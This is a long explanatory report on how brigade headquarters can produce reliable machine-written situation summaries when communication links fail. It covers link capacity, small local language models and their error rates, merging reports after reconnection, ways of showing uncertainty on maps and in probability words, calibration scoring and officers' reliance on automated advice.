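Real links are slower because error correction uses part of the capacity and units share the channel. If twelve battalions share it equally, the full image takes 22 hours. Software therefore has to split large files into pieces and resume sending after each outage, and it should send a piece only when no report is waiting.

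In the 10 seconds it takes to send a page of prose, C could send fifteen contact reports. The reports also carry the observer, the means and the observation time as separate fields, which the brigade needs for checking and merging. If C sent prose, the brigade's software would have to extract those facts and could get them wrong. So C should send facts and let software at the brigade write the sentences. Each report still needs a short line of free text for the unexpected, such as "engines behind the ridge, all stopped at once".

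The software can discard a queued position for C's command post when a newer one arrives, but it must keep every contact report, because each may describe a different event. It should send a correction to an earlier report as early as a contact report, since the brigade may be acting on the mistake.

The 20-byte message takes the least capacity to send, and it lets the brigade treat C's silence about the enemy as information. But any transmission can give away C's position, so a unit in hiding may prefer to agree in advance when it will next report.

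### Models that run with the unit

To write prose locally, a unit needs a model on its computer before the link fails. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a 3.66-gigabyte model on an Android tablet for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Sending that model at 2,400 bits per second would take 141 days.

Some large language models can run on a good laptop. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. It was already available in November 2025, when Johansson and Riihonen wrote that large language models needed a regional cloud and that only simpler language software, including some summarisation programs, could run on a local server. By May 2026, Hazy Research's *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026) put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the leading cloud models on most personal tasks, such as helping with daily work.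 Security is another reason for headquarters to run models locally. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) points out that networks with no outside connection cannot use cloud services, because queries would carry sensitive data over public channels.

In the summarisation test of *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), the smallest versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, produced more fabricated content than larger ones and kept less closely to the requested length.

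Ren's model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B with about 4 billion parameters, failed differently. Ren gave it the right guideline passages for 2,989 medical questions and counted the answers that contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims. Gemma 4 did so in 2.6 to 3.6 per cent of answers, depending on the prompt, and Qwen3.5-397B, a model about a hundred times larger, in 1.0 to 3.7 per cent. Gemma 3n, an older model of the same small size as Gemma 4, did so in 6.3 to 6.7 per cent, so size alone does not determine the error rate. The true rates are probably higher for all three, because the count started from errors flagged by an automatic detector, which missed some.

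The small model's weakness was leaving things out. On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, it first answered about a third with little more than advice to see a doctor. A new prompt cut such answers to 3 per cent and doubled the share of key facts its replies included to 28 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the large model. When a longer prompt asked for still more detail, the share of potentially harmful answers fell to 4 per cent for the large model but rose to 17 per cent for the small one. A commander with a small model may therefore read "enemy armour is active in the area" when the report gave ten tanks, a crossroads and a time. If staff prompt the model for more detail, it may add details that no report contains. A fixed line for number, place and time, filled in by ordinary code, avoids both problems.

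Compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter, which makes it fit on the tablet, barely changed the share of key facts it gave, which was 33 per cent when compressed and 32 per cent at 16 bits. Answers took about 43 seconds on the tablet's main processor and 19 on its graphics chip, though the newer prompt makes them longer and slower. On the graphics chip, output broke down once the input passed roughly 5,000 tokens, so Ren capped it at 4,096. At four characters a token, that is about 80 contact reports of 200 bytes, with no room left for instructions or an answer. A local summary should therefore show how many of the waiting reports it covers.

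These are medical questions, graded by other language models, and Ren has not tested the system in a clinic. *WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer to the battlefield, though it tests decisions instead of summaries. It scored models from 0 to 1 on 136 tactical scenarios and then added contradictory intelligence. When 40 per cent of the intelligence was contradictory, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough for a phone, was of little use even with clean information, and fell from 0.17 to 0.06. Switching to a better model would not make a contradictory set of reports safe to act on.

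Changing the model can also affect how well automatic checks on its output work. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four error detectors on two compressed 3-billion-parameter models. Semantic entropy, a form of repeated sampling, ranked last on one model and first on the other. The reversal may be chance, because the two models answered only 12 and 5 of the 200 trivia questions correctly and the differences between detectors were within the margin of error. It is still a reason to retest a detector on the local model before relying on it.

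### Vendors' claims and field pilots

The evidence on the best-documented military edge model comes from its vendor. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-20b further on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents, and reported that it matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on most military tests. Across four sets of questions, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, EdgeRunner won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

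A tie here means only that the test could not detect a difference. On the combat medic questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner made 32 per cent more errors than GPT-5, and this counted as a tie because the set had only 446 questions. At high effort it made about 69 per cent more errors and lost. EdgeRunner AI keeps the questions secret, citing national security, and a language model graded the answers. The questions covered doctrine, and none required a summary of incoming reports. GPT-5 has since had several successors. In 2026 the company announced a model built with the Army's AI integration center. *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, published by EdgeRunner AI, gives error reductions of up to 37 per cent on six new benchmarks, which the partners wrote themselves.

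When the network fails, Legion Intelligence's laptop-sized system, Centurion III, switches from cloud models such as GPT-5.5 to local ones such as Gemma 4 or gpt-oss-20b "without operator intervention", according to Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026). This saves the operator a step, but it also removes the point at which the operator would have noticed the change, so the commander may not know that a much smaller model is now writing the summaries. ExecutiveBiz's *Legion Intelligence Introduces Edge AI Offerings* (2026) adds that the system keeps its audit log while disconnected. The log helps with a later investigation, but the commander needs to see the model's name and the time its data stopped updating at the top of the summary.

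Legion's system supported the intelligence staff of the XVIII Airborne Corps under contested communications in the Scarlet Dragon 26-01 exercise. In a case study, Legion Intelligence describes the system as fully disconnected during the exercise and credits it with cutting the time needed to produce intelligence from hours to minutes. Neither account gives an error rate, so the staff may have worked faster but made more mistakes.

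Official accounts are hardly more specific about accuracy. From 3 to 20 March 2026, the Marine Corps ran an exercise at five sites under Project Dynamis, its program for AI in battle management. DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) reports that the team worked on ways for lower units to use Maven's data over degraded links, but gives no figures on what those units received. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026) found it hard to establish whether the Marines' experiments had ever cut off access to the cloud. The Marines will now evaluate software from Ditto that lets radios, phones and drones pass data directly to each other without a server. It could help C reach the brigade through A, but it would also produce more relayed reports, which would increase the need to record their routes.

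Special Operations Command Pacific is trying smaller computing nodes, each meant for a battalion instead of a division. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* reports that Joshua Hobgood of Amazon Web Services, which is helping to build them, told a company conference that the design assumed a connection up to the point of conflict, with most of the analysis done in Amazon's cloud. The partners later found that small models could do more of the work in the field. If a war starts with an attack on the links, the first summaries will rest on whatever the nodes already held. The Army's plans are at an earlier stage. Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) describes a "model armory" for delivering AI tools to soldiers near the front.

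iHLS's *When AI Starts Making Faster Battlefield Decisions Than Humans* describes an unnamed command aid that flagged missing enemy units and kept accurate recall during jamming. The tests were simulations, and iHLS took part of its account from another website, so the article is weak evidence of how the system would perform in the field.

### Two headquarters with two pictures

When C loses its link, its staff keep working. By 10:30 C's map may show the tanks driving north while the brigade's shows them at the crossroads, though neither staff has made a mistake. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander, who runs Scaleout, which sells local AI software, compares central and local systems. A central system gives everyone the same picture but can fail with a single link, while local systems keep working with partial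 or stale pictures. Hellander prefers a mixture that treats disconnection as "a designed operating state with explicit limits".

In 2002 Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved Eric Brewer's conjecture that a system whose computers lose contact with each other cannot guarantee both consistency, meaning that every answer reflects the latest change, and availability, meaning that every request gets an answer. Suppose C's staff record that the tanks have left while the link to the brigade is down. If an officer at the brigade then asks the brigade's computer where the tanks are, it can only give the old answer or none.

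A headquarters can make that choice separately for each kind of information. For enemy sightings it should choose availability, because a commander is better off with an old position marked as old than with a blank screen. For facts where a mistake can kill people, it should choose consistency. If C moves its scouts forward at 10:20, the brigade's map still shows no friendly troops on the ground ahead of them, and the brigade's guns may fire on them. Until the link returns, the safe rule is that C's scouts do not cross the last agreed boundary and the brigade does not fire short of it. C loses some freedom under this rule, so the two staffs should agree in advance when it expires.

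When the link returns, the simplest reliable method is to merge the reports and then redraw the picture, instead of merging two finished pictures. Every report carries a unique identifier, so the software can pool both sets, drop duplicates and get the same result regardless of the order in which messages arrive. C's first message should give the number of reports in its queue, so that the brigade can tell whether it has received the whole backlog. C should then send its newest contact reports before the older ones.

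The software should order events by when they were observed. Suppose C's scouts saw the tanks at the crossroads at 09:58 and saw them leave at 10:12, and A sent a message at 10:20 that only repeated the 09:58 sighting. If the software sorts by sending time, A's message comes last and the summary wrongly puts the tanks back at the crossroads. Sorting by observation time places the message at 09:58, before the tanks left. Scouts who round their times cause more trouble than clocks, which are seldom the problem because an ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day. However, an enemy who imitates navigation signals can shift a clock that is set by them.

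A newer observation should replace an older one only if the world could have changed that way. If A saw the northern bridge intact at 10:15 and C saw it destroyed at 10:17, both reports can be true, because someone may have blown it up in between. If C saw it destroyed at 10:15 and A saw it intact at 10:17, one of them is wrong or was looking at a different bridge. Software that keeps only the latest report would show the bridge as intact, and a commander might send a column of trucks to a destroyed bridge. The summary should print both reports with their times and state what check would show which one is right.

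Deletions need records too. *Dynamo* (DeCandia and colleagues, 2007) describes the problem in the database behind Amazon's shopping carts. When two copies of a cart had diverged, the software combined them, so it never lost an item a customer had added, but items the customer had deleted could reappear. Two lists of enemy units would behave the same way. If the brigade removed a tank company from its list because a drone found it burnt out, and C's list still has it, combining the lists puts the company back. The brigade therefore has to store the removal as a separate report, with an observer and a time.

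When a report turns out to be wrong, the software can also use its record of each sentence's sources to list every sentence based on that report and every headquarters that received one. Without that list, the correction reaches only the people who read the next summary, not a staff officer who has already copied the error into an order.

### The brigade's summaries from 10:04 to 11:03

In the brigade example, C's last message before its link failed at 10:05 gave only its own position. Suppose also that at 10:22 the brigade lost its link to the division's data centre, and its software switched to a local model. At 10:04 every link still works:

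> All battalions are reporting normally. C's scouts saw ten enemy tanks at the crossroads at 09:58, through binoculars. No other unit has reported them. There has been no other enemy contact.

"No other enemy contact" is a fair statement because every battalion is reporting. By 10:10 C has missed one report:

> C is reporting irregularly and was last heard from at 10:05. C's scouts saw ten enemy tanks at the crossroads at 09:58. At 20 km/h, the tanks could now be up to 4 km from the crossroads. The other battalions report no contact.

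C has been "lost" since 10:20, when it missed a third report in a row. The 10:30 summary is the one the commander needs most:

> Brigade has heard nothing from C since 10:05 and does not know the situation in C's area. C may be under attack. C's scouts saw ten enemy tanks at the crossroads at 09:58. At 10:20 A reported ten tanks at the same place, but it may have been passing on C's sighting. If so, the tanks could now be up to 11 km from the crossroads. Brigade is asking A whether it saw the tanks itself. A smaller local model has written this summary since the link to division failed at 10:22, and the summary includes nothing from division after that time.

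At 10:40 A's radio operator confirms having passed on C's message, and the link to division returns at 10:50. C reconnects at 11:00, and its backlog of twelve reports takes a few seconds to send. The 11:03 summary begins with the changes:

> C has been back in contact since 11:00. Its generator had failed, and it was not under attack. All 12 delayed reports have arrived, but two photographs are still to come. We have learned since 10:30 that the tanks left the crossroads at 10:12, heading north. C's scouts last saw them at 10:25, 3 km north of the crossroads, and their present position is unknown. The 10:04, 10:10 and 10:30 summaries wrongly gave a count of ten tanks. C's scouts now report eight tanks and two recovery vehicles. A's 10:20 report only passed on C's sighting. Division and A received the 10:30 summary and have this correction. The division's model has been writing the summaries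 again since 10:50.

The 10:30 warning about C was a false alarm, but it does not belong under "wrong", because it gave a possibility and the generator failure was one of the ordinary explanations. If the software listed every such warning as an error, staff would start to discount later ones.

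## Showing uncertainty on maps and in words

Three of the brigade's summaries reported ten tanks without any sign of uncertainty, and C's scouts later corrected the count to eight tanks and two recovery vehicles. Any doubts the scouts had at 09:58 could help the commander only if the summary included them in a form that a tired officer would notice and read correctly. In studies of soldiers and civilians, researchers have tested many ways of showing uncertainty, and several made no measurable difference to the accuracy of decisions.

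### What can be uncertain

A map reader may be unsure what vehicles a symbol represents, where they are, when somebody saw them, what they will do next, or whether anybody is still watching the area. A "70% confidence" label beside the symbol does not show which of these is in doubt.

| In doubt | On the map | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A question mark in the symbol, or a label such as "enemy 70%" | "Vehicles at the mill, probably enemy" |
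| Place | A circle or ellipse around the symbol | "Within 4 km of the crossroads" |
| Time | The observation time beside the symbol | "Seen at 09:58" |
| Intention | An arrow for the most likely route and an outline for the possible ones | "Likely to turn north, but could hold" |
| Coverage | Hatching over the area that has stopped reporting | "Nothing from C's area since 10:05" |

NATO has a standard symbol for uncertainty about an object's location. In a manual, the mapping software company Luciad calls it an "area of uncertainty", a circle or ellipse showing where the object is most likely to be. The software calculates the area from the last reported position and the sensor's accuracy, so by that description it doesn't account for the report's age. At 10:30 the map could show a circle 100 metres wide around a crossroads that tanks might have left half an hour earlier. Staff would need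 a second outline that grows over time to show where the tanks could have moved.

*Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review written for Australia's defence department, lists eleven types of uncertainty. Some match rows of the table above. For example, geometric uncertainty (the region in which an observed object lies) matches place, and currency (the time since the event) matches time. Uncertainty about enemy intention is not listed separately, although US researchers chose to study it first after talking to Marines.

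### Drawing the enemy's next move

St. John, Callan and colleagues (2000), in *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 28 Marine officers and senior sergeants five minutes to study a battle map. Some saw only the enemy's current positions and had to work out the next moves themselves. Others also had text boxes with forecasts such as "2K SSE or 1K E", meaning that in six hours a unit would be two kilometres to the south-south-east or one to the east. The rest saw the forecasts drawn, either as dotted arrows to the most likely position or as outlines, called blobs, around everywhere the unit might be. Each Marine then drew the enemy's present and future positions from memory on a map without the enemy units.

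The Marines who had seen arrows remembered the direction of movement better than those who had read the text (p = 0.01) or had no forecast (p = 0.02). Those who had seen blobs also did better than those who had read the text (p = 0.05). The text boxes gave no measurable advantage over having no forecast. No display improved memory of units' current or exact future positions, because a Marine who misplaced a unit also misplaced its forecast.

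This evidence is modest. Each group had about seven people, and the researchers deliberately chose a lenient statistical test because the work was exploratory. Their figures also imply that they counted several enemy units per Marine as separate observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. They measured memory and assumed that better memory leads to better decisions. Still, the results suggest that when the reader has a map, a summary should show directions and distances on it, not only describe them in words. In interviews afterwards, many Marines asked for both drawings together, with blobs showing what the enemy could do and arrows showing what it would most likely do.

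People can mistake an outline on a map for a firm boundary. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020) cites research showing that people tend to see no risk outside the cone on a hurricane map, although the cone should contain the storm's track only 66 per cent of the time. An outline around the brigade's tanks therefore needs a label to show whether it marks everywhere they could have reached or the much smaller area where they probably are.

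### Showing what a target is

Other experiments dealt with software that guesses whether a target is hostile. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025) compared ways of displaying the probability for such a guess on the Tactical Awareness Kit, a map application for soldiers. One design printed the probability on a label beside the target. The other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the details. A simulation moved the units on the map and paused at decision points so that the researchers could test how well each user understood the situation. Users understood it better with the labels, which showed all the probabilities at once. The sample was small, and the study compared only these two designs.

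An older experiment seems to contradict this. As Chung and Wark describe it, Finger and Bisantz (2002) showed radar contacts as icons that changed by degrees from a friendly symbol to a hostile one. People who saw only the icons made better decisions than those who also saw a numerical probability. Chung and Wark suspect the added number caused information overload. The two results are compatible if decisions depend on how easily the reader gets the probability. In the hover design, readers had to hover to see the probability, while the blended icon already conveyed it and the number added more to read.

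Showing the probability can also change which mistakes people make. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested 36 US soldiers in a virtual street and analysed the results of 29. A figure in uniform walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier decided from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. In one condition the headset drew only a box around the figure. In the others it added a bar or a row of ten dots showing the software's estimate of the threat, updated ten times a second.

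The researchers predicted that the estimates would make the soldiers more accurate, but there was little sign that they did. With the box alone, soldiers were careful about calling someone an enemy, since a wrong "enemy" call means firing on one's own side. When a distant figure wore unmixed camouflage, 18 per cent of their "enemy" calls were wrong, compared with 38 per cent of their "friendly" calls. With the row of dots, the rates were 33 and 37 per cent. The ranges around the 18 and 33 per cent rates overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the extra caution also disappeared with the bar. For close figures, it remained.

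Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could see less for themselves. The researchers had programmed the estimate to become more accurate as the figure approached, so the soldiers relied on it most at a distance, where it was least accurate. A commander whose links have failed is in a similar position, with fewer ways to check a summary based on fewer reports.

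### Waiting, acting and avoiding doubt

In their second experiment, St. John and colleagues gave 120 Marines three short battle problems in which an enemy unit was approaching. The map showed either the unit's size and type, a best guess at its size, or a question mark. Each Marine could act as if the unit were small, act as if it were large, or wait for more intelligence.

Marines with less than the median 14 days in a command post chose to wait more often as the uncertainty grew, while those with more time chose in much the same way whatever the map showed. Rank and years of service did not predict the choice, and neither group took longer when the uncertainty was higher. Because all three options were reasonable, the experiment can't show whether the experienced Marines were judging well or ignoring the uncertainty shown on the map. Chung and Wark describe a 2001 study by Kobus and colleagues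 that gives some support to the idea that they were judging well. In that study, experienced Marines in a virtual command post acted faster than inexperienced ones while the situation was still unclear, and their plans were more accurate.

In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization*, people used maps to choose a helicopter landing site in the mountains. Some worked against a time limit, and some maps had black dots over areas where the data were uncertain. Neither the limit nor the dots changed how often people chose correctly. But when two sites were equally good, people tended to avoid the one with dots, even if its landing distance was better. They were supposed to weigh distance and uncertainty equally. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh possible losses more heavily than equal gains.

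Software that marks doubt unevenly could mislead a headquarters. Suppose a drone has examined the northern route and found two doubtful spots, while nobody has looked at the southern route. A map that marks only the two spots makes the southern route look safer. The software also has to mark the southern route as unexamined.

Riveiro and colleagues (2014) tested 22 experienced operators on a time-limited air defence task. According to Chung and Wark, operators did better with uncertainty drawn on the screen, needing fewer attempts to settle on an identification and picking out more hostile and suspect targets. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization* cites the same experiment as showing no change in accuracy. Both descriptions could be right, since an operator who calls more targets hostile may catch more real threats and also raise more false alarms.

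### Words of probability

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, wrote in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that the drafters' duty had been to decide how likely an attack was and find words that conveyed exactly that. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. The CIA later asked aircraft pilots to put numbers on such words. According to *Quantifying the qualities of language*, their answers also varied widely, although they were a small group from the same profession.

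American analysts now have an official scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
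| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI also separates likelihood, the chance of an event, from confidence, which reflects the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An officer might put the chance that C is under attack at 64 per cent with low confidence, because nobody has recorded how often C's radio fails. ODNI bars analysts from putting the two in the same sentence, since a reader could take "high confidence" to mean "very likely". National Intelligence University researchers count the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress required better practice in 2004, and the first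 version of the directive followed in 2007.

A probability scale helps only when writers use it and readers understand it the same way. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the yardstick, and proposes reducing it from seven steps to four. This is one person's recollection, but it seems plausible for staff writing in a hurry.

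Allies use different scales to define words of probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several, including NATO's, in which "likely" covers 60 to 90 per cent. An American officer who writes "likely" may mean 57 per cent, which is below that range, while an officer using the NATO scale may mean 85 per cent, which an American would call "very likely".

Most readers see words such as "likely" without a scale that defines them. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies in which people assigned numbers to such words. "Very likely" averaged 84 per cent, inside the American band, but individual answers varied widely. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person's interpretation tends to stay the same over time. One officer may therefore always take "likely" to mean at least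 50 per cent while another takes it to mean at least 75, and the two could work together for months without noticing the difference.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier psychological research finding that people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A "likely" ambush may therefore sound more probable than a "likely" delay. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions that found broad agreement across populations on what most of the expressions mean, with "possible" as the notable exception.

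Printing the numbers beside the word is an easy remedy. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four ways of presenting the American scale to 924 people online. One put the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Mandel and Irwin (2021), who re-analysed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, note that readers' interpretations then overlapped much more with the official meaning than they did under the usual practice. The participants were not commanders in a crisis, but a headquarters could easily adopt this format, because ordinary code can add the range every time a term from the scale appears.

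The code should not let a language model turn a scout's "likely" into a percentage. Earlier research cited by *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that models interpret probability words much as people do, but that prior beliefs about a statement distort a model's interpretation far more than a person's. A model may therefore assign too low a number to a surprising report from a scout. It is safer to keep the scout's word and mark it as the scout's.

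Models may also choose probability words badly. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compared models' usage with a table of average human values and found that the two differ. Even a model that matched the table would confuse some readers, because people's interpretations vary around the average. In one of the studies behind the table, the middle half of people's answers for "likely" ranged from 55 to 85 per cent.

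### Scoring stated probabilities

Once a summary gives numbers, a staff can check them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each statement, take the stated probability p and an outcome o, which is 1 if the statement proved true and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

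A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. In the invented example below, one program gives percentages and another writes unqualified statements, which amounts to claiming 100 per cent certainty in each.

| Statement | Outcome | Stated probability | Penalty | Flat prose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ford is passable | True | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| The column will turn north | True | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
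| The vehicles at the mill are enemy | False | 30% | 0.09 | 100% | 1 |
| Battalion C is under attack | False | 80% | 0.64 | 100% | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.21 | | 0.50 |

The flat prose scored worse than answering "50 per cent" every time, which would score 0.25. Most of the first program's penalty comes from its warning about C, but the warning may still have been a good one, since one in five warnings at 80 per cent should turn out false. Judging such warnings takes many cases. Even with 50 independent warnings at 80 per cent from a perfectly calibrated program, anywhere from about 70 to 90 per cent of them could easily come true.

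Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose that 20 of every 100 silences mean an attack. A program that gives a 20 per cent chance of attack at every silence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), but it doesn't help the commander distinguish one silence from another. A better program uses the weather, planned radio silence and the state of neighbouring links to sort the silences. It gives 25 of them a 64 per cent chance of attack, and 16 of those are attacks. It gives the other 75 about a 5 per cent chance, and 4 of those are attacks. This program is just as well calibrated, but its score is about 0.10 and it helps the commander decide where to send the drone.

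### How well models know when they are wrong

A program can estimate a language model's confidence by asking the model for a percentage, training a second model to predict errors, or sampling several answers and measuring how far they agree. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) used agreement between samples to train models to hedge. It split an answer into assertions, compared each with the full text of other samples, and matched the resulting confidence to hedging phrases, using studies of how readers usually interpret such phrases.

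That makes the wording better reflect how consistent the model's samples are, so an error that recurs in every sample, such as counting A's relayed report as a second sighting, would be stated without a hedge.

*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found that recent models are sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident, and that existing measures of uncertainty suit short answers but do not capture the meaning and structure of longer ones. In its own tests, which used questions and answers, models that reasoned step by step tended to be better calibrated and smaller models needed more correction. When a unit falls back on a small local model, percentages that were sound on the large model may therefore not be sound on the small one.

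One problem with a single confidence figure is that it is ambiguous. A banner reading "confidence 95%" could refer to the typical statement or the whole text, and a hurried reader won't ask which. If a summary contains 20 independent statements and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, break a report into small questions and attach a confidence score to individual claims. They tested the search model at the core of their system with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On a set of difficult search questions, their model had a normalised error of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for GPT-4.1, so the improvement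 over the best rival was small. The test covered single questions, so it does not establish how well calibrated the scores are in a finished report, and the rival models date from 2025 or earlier.

Yuan and colleagues explain that their model's confidence scores reflect how well the evidence gathered so far supports a conclusion and do not directly estimate the probability that it is right. But a reader who sees "0.8" will almost certainly take it as that probability. The researchers also report that their method significantly increased users' trust. That would help a commander only if the extra trust went to reliable claims.

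Wording and format also affect how readers judge a statement before they think about the evidence. In an experiment described by Chung and Wark, people considered advice more reliable as simple text than when an on-screen face delivered it. Machine summaries are usually plain text, so readers start with some trust in them. We lack direct evidence on how officers in a real headquarters respond to hedged machine prose, but the studies of probability words suggest that two officers would often interpret the same hedge differently.

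### When more information about uncertainty does harm

Displaying every doubt in a summary may not improve a commander's decisions. Chung and Wark cite an experiment by Leitner and Buttenfield (2000) in which people used maps to choose sites among wetlands. Marking uncertain data improved the choice of a site for a conservation area, which was the easy task. It made no difference for an airport, which was the hard task and so closer to the decisions commanders mostly need help with.

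Detail can also make decisions worse. Chung and Wark report that in a study by Omodei and colleagues (2005), people given more detailed information performed worse than people given less, but rated their own performance higher. The suggested reason is that, under time pressure, they tried to gather everything available and gave the important items too little attention. Users' preferences are also a poor guide to which display works. Map users in other studies liked colour saturation as a sign of uncertainty although it worked badly, so a headquarters that chose a display by asking its officers could pick the wrong one.

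An Israeli experiment comes closest to a commander's working conditions. Brickner, Sheffer and colleagues (2007), in *Better Decision Making Through Representation and Reduction of Uncertainty*, ran 16 military experts through six simulated missions with five decisions in each. Half saw standard symbols, and half saw symbols with added marks for uncertainty. The marks had no overall effect on the quality of decisions but had a significant effect at 7 of the 30 decision points, where chance alone would produce one or two such results. The marks may therefore matter in particular situations, but 16 people are too few to say which.

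At each decision, participants could also take some time to get more information from one or two sources. Those who asked for it made better decisions, but many did not ask. Afterwards, participants called the uncertainty marks a useful idea, but their performance only partly supported this.

Brickner and colleagues recommended offering uncertainty as an optional layer on the display. Their participants left available information unused, which is a reason not to hide anything vital in that layer. The Tactical Awareness Kit study also favoured details that users did not have to look for. As with source details, doubts that could change the decision should come first. Doubt about whether the tanks are an older or newer model can usually wait in a lower layer. C's silence belongs in the first sentence because it could change where the brigade sends its reserve.

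### Two versions of the 10:30 sentence

Here is a poor version, in which each statement is defensible:

> With moderate confidence, it is possible that ten tanks remain near the crossroads, with no contact reported by Battalion C.

The summary combines a confidence level with a likelihood, which ODNI forbids, and it uses the likelihood word whose meaning readers agree on least. "Near" could mean 500 metres or 10 kilometres. The reader cannot tell when anybody last saw the tanks, and "no contact reported" makes a battalion that has stopped reporting sound like one that has not met the enemy.

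A better version is no longer:

> C's scouts saw ten enemy tanks at the crossroads at 09:58, and C, silent since 10:05, is very likely (80–95%) under attack.

The sighting has a time but no percentage because the scouts reported it as something they saw. The probability applies only to what the staff inferred, and the range keeps readers from supplying their own meaning. A's report may be a copy, so it can go in the next sentence. On the map, the tank symbol would stay at the crossroads with the label "09:58", inside an outline marked "furthest possible, 11 km". Hatching would cover C's area.

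The range comes from the 84 per cent calculated earlier with invented failure rates. A staff without real rates from its own logs should write "silent since 10:05, cause unknown, no report rules out an attack" and still send the drone. Even with good logs, 84 per cent is close to the edge of the "very likely" band, so slightly different rates would change the wording to "likely". If the wording changes between two summaries, the officer should check whether any new report arrived before treating the change as meaningful.

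## How people come to rely on summaries too much or too little

The better version of the 10:30 sentence warns the commander that nobody has heard from C since 10:05. The warning doesn't help if the commander skims past it because every other summary that morning was right, or ignores the whole summary because yesterday's contained a blunder. Researchers have measured both habits, mostly in civilians doing simple tasks, but also in a few experiments with soldiers.

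### Counting right and wrong reliance

Measuring reliance requires knowing which advice was right. Experimenters therefore use tasks with known answers, and a headquarters can use an exercise in which the umpires know where every unit is. For example, an officer in such an exercise could accept or reject each of 100 statements from machine-written summaries.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects | Total |
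|---|---|---|---|
| Statement is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Statement is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong statements that the officer accepted, here 15 of 20, or 75 per cent. Under-reliance is the share of right statements that the officer rejected, here 4 of 80, or 5 per cent. The officer judged 81 of the 100 statements correctly. A colleague who accepted none of the wrong statements but rejected 19 of the right ones, nearly a quarter, would also score 81. Their accuracy scores alone would not show that the two officers need opposite training.

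These counts do not reveal whether the summary changed anyone's mind, because the officer may have accepted a wrong statement that matched an existing belief. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, and in 20 of them people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. With that extra answer, researchers can calculate two further measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

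relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

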